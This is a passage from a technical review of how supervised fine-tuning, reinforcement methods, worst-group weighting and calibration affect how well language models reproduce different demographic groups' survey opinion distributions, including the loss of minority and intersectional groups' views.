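Their SFT baseline learned from the same prompts and full distributions. Both methods trained on standard probability distributions, such as coin flips and the binomial, rather than opinions. The errors below are total variation distances, minus the distance that random variation alone would give a perfect sampler. The first two rows leave out one family of distributions with many rare outcomes.

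| Test | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distributions | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

SFT was closer to the target on the training distributions and on similar new ones. GRPO did slightly better on new families, reducing error by 36% compared with 31% for SFT, but that difference is small relative to the uncertainty. A separate GRPO run with the same number of samples reduced error by 34%, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

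GRPO's clearest advantage was that it preserved the model's other abilities, but the training settings may explain this. GRPO had a KL penalty that kept the trained model close to the starting model, while SFT had no penalty and a learning rate five times as high. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune SFT to preserve these abilities. They also cite earlier work in which a gentler supervised method reportedly caused little change on a chat benchmark. Adding the same KL penalty to SFT would make the comparison fairer.

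Arabi and colleagues also trained a model with GRPO on a mixture of GlobalOpinionQA questions and descriptions of coloured balls in an urn. Training reduced the error on new opinion questions from 0.26 to 0.03, but the prompt listed each answer's percentage, so the model only had to sample from those figures. Without the percentages, training reduced the error from 0.31 to 0.11. This second result combines opinion questions with urn descriptions in which the balls could still be counted, so it doesn't show how well the model predicted each country's answers. The opinion results don't include an SFT model for comparison.

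### Which comparisons isolate the algorithm

| Study | Target | How the model knows the group | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Replies for each group's modal answer | Separate weights | SFT and DPO | DPO matches modal answers more often |
| Zhao, Dang and Grover | Each group's answer distribution | Separate weights for SFT, example answers for the predictor | SFT and a supervised predictor | The predictor does better with few answers |
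| Yao and colleagues | Opinions in survey proportions | Separate model per country | SFT, DPO and GDPO | DPO is worse than SFT, and GDPO is best |
| Li and colleagues | Share of simulated people who prefer a response | One population, no groups | SFT and GRPO | GRPO with the Brier reward is best |
| Arabi and colleagues | Full probability distribution | The prompt describes the distribution | SFT and GRPO | SFT fits training targets better, and GRPO preserves other abilities |

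Two comparisons come close to isolating the effect of the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues used the same starting models, chosen replies and number of examples for SFT and DPO, so the main differences were DPO's use of rejected replies and the learning rates. Arabi and colleagues used the same distributions and prompts for SFT and GRPO, but different penalties, learning rates and amounts of training.

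Yao and colleagues' comparison of SFT with DPO only tests the effect of adding DPO to a model that has already learned the survey proportions. Adding DPO also means more training, but that can't easily explain why the match got worse, since the formula predicts the same shift towards the majority. Their comparison of SFT with GDPO mainly tests two supervised losses. The other two studies change both the data and the method, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

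## Minority preferences lost even when each group has its own targets

SubPOP is the strongest case for supervised fine-tuning. Suh and colleagues used each group's own response distributions as training targets and named the group in the prompt, so neither pooled labels nor missing group names can explain the errors that remain after training.

### What SubPOP achieved

SubPOP has 3,362 questions, including the General Social Survey test, and its 22 groups have equal numbers of training examples. Suh and colleagues report that fine-tuning cut the average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA by 32% to 46% compared with the best baseline, but the distances in their results table imply 32% to 40%:

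| Model | Best prompt | After fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% |

The remaining distance is about 0.10, while the survey's resampling error is about 0.03. A model ten times the size of Llama-2-7B gets only slightly closer.

For Llama-2-7B, groups with no training data gained almost as much as the 22 that had it, which each closed 38% to 54% of the gap between prompting error and resampling error. The average was 45% for the four age groups and 43% for the full list of unseen groups. The gains were less even for Llama-3-70B:

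| Group | Resampling error | Llama-2-7B | Gap closed | Llama-3-70B | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.021 | 0.162 to 0.091 | 50% | 0.154 to 0.078 | 57% |
| Liberals | 0.022 | 0.192 to 0.100 | 54% | 0.126 to 0.081 | 43% |
| White | 0.012 | 0.176 to 0.097 | 48% | 0.131 to 0.084 | 39% |
| Black | 0.031 | 0.151 to 0.102 | 41% | 0.116 to 0.085 | 36% |
| Muslims | 0.089 | 0.202 to 0.159 | 38% | 0.171 to 0.144 | 33% |
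| Hindus | 0.079 | 0.211 to 0.160 | 39% | 0.181 to 0.157 | 24% |

Fine-tuning improved Llama-2-7B least for Muslims and Hindus of the 22 groups. The difference between groups is larger if the squares of sampling error and model error add up to the square of the total error. Under that assumption, fine-tuning removed 45% of the model's own error for white respondents and 27% for Muslims.

### Targets from few respondents

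A model trained on a small sample learns the sample's random errors along with the group's opinions. This appears as a large distance and a wide confidence interval for small groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models with 63 demographic profiles from the World Values Survey, and its intervals narrow steadily as the number of respondents per profile rises.

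*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* measures how much of this noise fine-tuning removes. The researchers drew small samples from five large surveys and treated the full surveys as the truth. The samples' average Wasserstein distance from the truth was 0.135. Models fine-tuned on the samples using SubPOP's method had distances between 0.119 and 0.139. They did little better than the raw samples, and Llama-3-8B did slightly worse.

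One repair is to move each noisy target towards the answers of the whole population. How far to move it depends on how unusual the group is. Suppose only 30 people from group Z answered, and their true split is 10/20/70. The expected squared error from sampling is

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3)/30 = 0.015

The squared difference between Z's answers and the population's 47/33/20 is 0.404. The best fraction by which to move Z's target towards the population is the expected squared sampling error divided by the sum of that error and the squared difference, or about 4%. For 30 people from group X, whose 60/30/10 is close to the population's answers, the best fraction is 39%. Moving Z's target by 39% would put it 0.20 from Z's true answers even without sampling error. Shrinkage towards the population helps groups that resemble the majority, but using the same fraction for every group would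 distort the opinions of those that don't.

Distribution Shift Alignment instead shares the differences between groups. It first fine-tunes the model on each group's observed answers. It then estimates how a trait shifts answers by comparing all pairs of groups that differ only in that trait, such as rural and urban residents of the same age and education. It applies this shift to the larger group's predicted answers to get a new target for the smaller group, and updates only the smaller group's prediction. The resulting models were 0.103 to 0.113 from the truth, and the researchers estimate that the method matches the accuracy of a sample two to three times as large.

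This depends on each trait having the same effect regardless of a person's other traits. If religion affected opinions differently in cities and in the countryside, the shared shift would be wrong for both. The main results also average over all backgrounds, so they don't show how much the smallest groups gained.

### Questions a group was never asked

Per-group targets cover only the questions in the training set. On any other question, the model has to infer a group's answer from related questions or from what it learned before fine-tuning, so the error varies by topic. SubPOP's training polls include none on guns, and Llama-2-7B's distance on the OpinionQA gun poll fell by only 24%, from 0.191 to 0.145. On trust in science it fell by 67%, from 0.159 to 0.053.

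Llama-3-70B did much better than the smaller model on guns, at 0.084, but worse on trust in science, also at 0.084. Its distances on all 14 polls were between 0.078 and 0.099. A larger model seems to depend less on whether the training data covered the topic, although its average error is still far from zero.

Sharing shifts between groups also helps on new questions. On unseen World Values Survey questions, Distribution Shift Alignment produced distances 18% to 21% lower than ordinary fine-tuning across three models. Another option is to ask a small sample the new question and fine-tune on their answers, which is cheaper than a full poll but brings back the sampling error.

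Predicted answers, which Srewa and colleagues use to fill such gaps, can't add information about a group that the predictor lacks.

### A loss dominated by large groups

A large group can still supply most of the training signal when each prompt names its group. Suppose that, early in training, a model splits its answers 47/33/20 whichever group the prompt names. The forward KL is 0.05 for X, 0.16 for Y and 0.62 for Z. With population weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, the groups contribute 0.034, 0.032 and 0.062 to the loss. The model fits Z by far the worst, but Z supplies less than half of the loss. With equal sampling, Z would supply 75%.

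Worst-group weighting adjusts the weights during training. The standard version, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), minimises the largest group loss instead of the average:

minimise over the model: max over groups g of L_g

After each step, the algorithm multiplies every group's weight by the exponential of its loss (usually scaled by a step size) and rescales the weights so they add up to one. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 1, the weights in the example become 25.7% for X, 28.7% for Y and 45.6% for Z. Training then concentrates on Z until its loss falls.

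The weighting matters most when the model can't separate the groups. For the model described earlier that treats Y and Z as one group, the results are:

| Weighting | Answer for Y and Z | Distance from Y | Distance from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 17/40/43 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Equal | 15/35/50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Worst group, KL loss | 15/35/50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Worst group, cross-entropy loss | 18/45/36 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

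The last row differs because cross-entropy includes the disagreement within a group, so even a perfect match leaves Y with a loss of 1.03 and Z with 0.80. The algorithm therefore gives most of the weight to Y, which leaves Z worse off than under population weights. Using KL instead of cross-entropy avoids this.

Sampling noise can mislead the algorithm in a similar way by making small groups look worse served than they are. Subtracting an estimate of each group's resampling error before comparing groups would reduce this problem.

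No study appears to have tested worst-group weighting on supervised fine-tuning with survey answers. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), Group DRO, a form of worst-group weighting, significantly improves accuracy for the worst-served group but slightly lowers average accuracy. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies Group DRO to reasoning problems grouped by difficulty, and *RobustDebias* (2026) applies it to sentences grouped by whether they mention topics such as gender or religion. In both of these papers, the groups are sets of texts rather than people who disagree.

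Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) tested equal sampling directly in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*. They used an experiment in which 929 American adults played attackers choosing between two defended targets, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on either random samples of the participants or samples balanced by ethnicity. Every fine-tuned model at least halved the distance between simulated and human beliefs, and all ethnic groups benefited. But balancing the sample didn't consistently help minorities, and white participants remained the best matched.

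This is weak evidence against equal sampling for opinion surveys. The smallest training sets had only about 30 participants, so each ethnic group supplied only a few. Adding demographic details to the prompt also made little difference, which suggests that ethnicity had little to do with people's choices in this task. Small groups may have had larger distances simply because their human data were noisier.

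Training a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each group prevents large groups from dominating because each adapter learns only from its own group's answers. Zhao and colleagues' sycophancy study used separate adapters, but its groups still gained unequally. Relying on one group's answers is also a serious drawback when that group has few respondents, and a group the survey left out has no adapter.

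### Missing groups and intersections

Fine-tuning on some groups can improve predictions for others, but the improvement varied among SubPOP's unseen groups. It closed 30% of the gap for Orthodox Christians and 28% for people whose race was listed as "Other", compared with an average of 43%. Suh and colleagues suspect that "Other" covers such varied backgrounds that the model can't infer that group's answers from the four racial groups it was trained on. For Orthodox Christians, sampling error is a more likely problem, since their resampling error was 0.083.

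Many of the other unseen groups lie between groups in the training data. A model that has learned the answers of people earning under $30,000 and over $100,000 can make a reasonable guess about those in between. Age is a better test because SubPOP's training data had no age groups, and the gains for age groups ranged from 38% to 55%.

Suh and colleagues leave intersectional groups, such as older Black women, as an open question. Accuracy for people who share two traits can be much lower than the score for either trait suggests. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) compared language models' answers with surveys from Chile and the United States. In one breakdown, accuracy was 0.74 for young men and 0.51 for senior women. Accuracy for women was 0.57 in every region, so neither a score for women nor one for a region would reveal the lower accuracy for senior women. The study prompted the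 models rather than fine-tuning them on survey data, so these figures don't measure the errors that remain after fine-tuning.

More survey data won't easily solve this. If Muslims make up 0.7% of a poll of 10,000 people and half are women, a target for Muslim women would be based on 35 respondents. Another option is to train on individual records. Lin and colleagues did this, adding annotated interviews, and report especially large gains in predicting the attitudes of rural residents, people aged 76 and over, the self-employed, and people on low and middle incomes. That is encouraging, but the attitude data came from only 161 interviews, which must have included very few people over 75.

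### Flattened and misplaced differences

A model can be close to every group's answers while missing what distinguishes the groups. It can give everyone nearly the same answer, or it can produce clear differences between the wrong groups. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, propose three scores to separate these problems:

- Accuracy is one minus the average distance from each group's answers.
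- Adaptability compares the typical distance between groups in the model with that in the survey. A ratio of 1 means that the model's groups differ as much as real ones do.
- Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, and shows whether the same pairs of groups are far apart.

One study compared models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with World Values Survey respondents in five countries, divided into up to 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of asking, the median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. Predicting the survey's average answer for every group was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything about particular groups.

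Two of the study's fine-tuning methods trained a separate adapter for each country, Germany and Mexico, on a single answer per question. The Mexican adapters moved the average answer closer to the survey's, but differences between groups within each country shrank. Median adaptability fell from 0.75 to 0.50 within Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 within Mexico. A separate adapter can therefore match a country's average answer more closely while representing its minorities worse.

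The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL-2B on SubPOP's data, and the results were poor even though the targets were full distributions for each group. The median adaptability ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.26, and the combined score fell in six of eight tests. The other two tests were about religious attendance, the question with the most similar items in SubPOP. The model's median combined score was 0.26 before training, 0.17 after training on SubPOP, and 0.33 after training on national response distributions instead.

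The authors caution that the test measured transfer from American groups to other countries, so it doesn't contradict SubPOP's results on American polls. The national distributions also had an advantage, because they included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries tested.

The combined score also has a weakness, because structure compares the distances between groups but ignores their direction. If a model swapped X's and Z's answers, its adaptability would be a perfect 1 and its structure 0.5. With an accuracy of 0.63, its combined score (the cube root of the product) would be 0.68, far above the median of 0.25 for the models in the study. Naming the wrong group in the prompt, or checking each group's average answer, would reveal the swap.

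Errors can also cancel when groups are pooled. In *Beyond the Mean* (2026), the distance between a fine-tuned survey simulator's answers and the real ones was 0.17 for all respondents, but 0.27 for conservatives, 0.22 for independents and 0.31 for liberals. Smaller samples explain some of the difference. But the confidence interval for all respondents ends at 0.22, while the intervals for conservatives and liberals start at 0.22 and 0.24, so the model's errors for these two groups probably partly offset each other.

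*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) proposes detecting stereotypes by comparing how much demographic traits explain people's answers with how much they explain the model's. If party membership explains 20% of the variation in people's answers but 80% in the model's, the model is exaggerating the importance of party.

The loss of variety within groups seems easier to fix. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning produced 19 combinations of beliefs in 929 simulations, while the human participants gave 340. Every fine-tuned version produced more than 200. But none reliably reproduced the relationships between variables in the original study, so the added variety was only partly realistic.

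### Calibrating the outputs

Supervised calibration corrects the percentages a model gives to survey answers without changing the model's weights. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* fits a regression that predicts the share of people who chose an answer from the share the model gave it. On new questions, the method adjusts each share separately and then rescales them to add up to 100%.

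The study covered 15 models and three surveys. Calibration improved alignment in 94.8% of setups, by an average of 16.3%, and one to ten examples were often enough. But the gains depended heavily on how the model gave its answers. For the five main models, the score rose by about 20 points when the distribution was estimated from five sampled answers and by about 5 points when the model wrote percentages. Five answers can only give shares in steps of 20%, so much of the larger gain may come from smoothing that coarse estimate.

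Groups that started with low scores gained most, while some that started with high scores lost accuracy. These are averages over the five models, using written percentages and prompts that didn't name the group:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| South America | 73.3 | 83.9 |
| Very conservative Americans | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

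With only four to six test examples per group, few of the individual changes were statistically significant. The regression's input also doesn't identify the group, so it can't learn a group's opinions and can only correct mistakes that many groups share, such as percentages that are too extreme.

The World Values Survey results suggest that calibration sometimes did even less. Before calibration, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral Large scored 75.2, 64.6 and 72.8. Afterwards, all three scored 80.3, and their scores matched at every income level. Such different models should not get identical scores unless the regression's output does not depend on their predictions. The regression may return the same number for every answer, which becomes an even split after rescaling. According to the study, calibration may smooth the answers too much, and a comparison with a uniform guess would show whether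 that happened here.

Fitting a separate regression for each group might preserve more of the differences between groups. The researchers expect this to help but leave it to future work. Separate regressions would need enough reliable answers from each group, which small groups often lack.

### Opinions that have changed

A fine-tuned model keeps giving the answers people gave when they were surveyed. If a group later changes its mind, the model's error for that group grows, and old test data won't show the increase. Suh and colleagues and the calibration study both mention this problem but don't test it.

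SubPOP's main test provides little evidence about predicting future opinions, because most of its test polls are older than its training polls. The training data come from polls 61 to 132 in Pew's series, and 12 of the 14 test polls, which come from OpinionQA, are earlier than that. For Llama-2-7B, the average distance after fine-tuning was 0.086 on the two polls from the training period and 0.105 on the earlier ones, although prompting had done about equally well on both sets. Changing opinion could explain this gap, but the topics also differ, and Llama-3-70B shows no such gap.

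A proper test would train a model on polls up to a certain date, then score its predictions for each group on questions the pollster repeated later. Adding the survey date to the prompt would let the model learn trends, and recent polls could update the model or its calibration. A small new sample might be enough to correct the national average but include too few people from a minority to detect a change in that group's views.

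### From survey answers to free text

A model that picks multiple-choice answers in the right proportions may not express the same opinions in conversation. In Yao and colleagues' study, GPT-2 Large's replies on American questions matched the opinion it had just written only 40% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. Such a model could match a minority answer's share exactly in a survey but rarely argue for that answer in a reply.

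Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of output. They fine-tuned three models on surveys and interviews, then had other language models rate simulated interview replies. Higher ratings are better, and a lower distance means that the survey answers are closer to those of real respondents:

| Model | Naturalness | Style match | Consistency | Survey distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.21 to 2.61 | 2.57 to 2.90 | 2.44 to 2.90 | 2.21 to 0.07 |
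| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.30 to 3.77 | 2.69 to 3.00 | 2.79 to 2.94 | 2.12 to 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.39 to 3.98 | 2.67 to 2.96 | 2.79 to 3.01 | 1.85 to 0.05 |

The survey answers improved greatly, while the interview ratings rose modestly and Mistral's replies became less natural. The training data included interviews, so even the modest gains can't be credited to the survey data alone. More importantly, the ratings measure fluency, tone and logic, not whether the opinions in the replies match the group's.

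Measuring that would require sorting many free-text replies for each group by opinion, using a classifier, and comparing the shares of each opinion with the survey. If the shares were wrong, the developer could train on replies as well as answer letters, with each opinion appearing as often as it does in the group, as Yao and colleagues did. The model may also need a separate training signal to keep its reply consistent with the chosen opinion.
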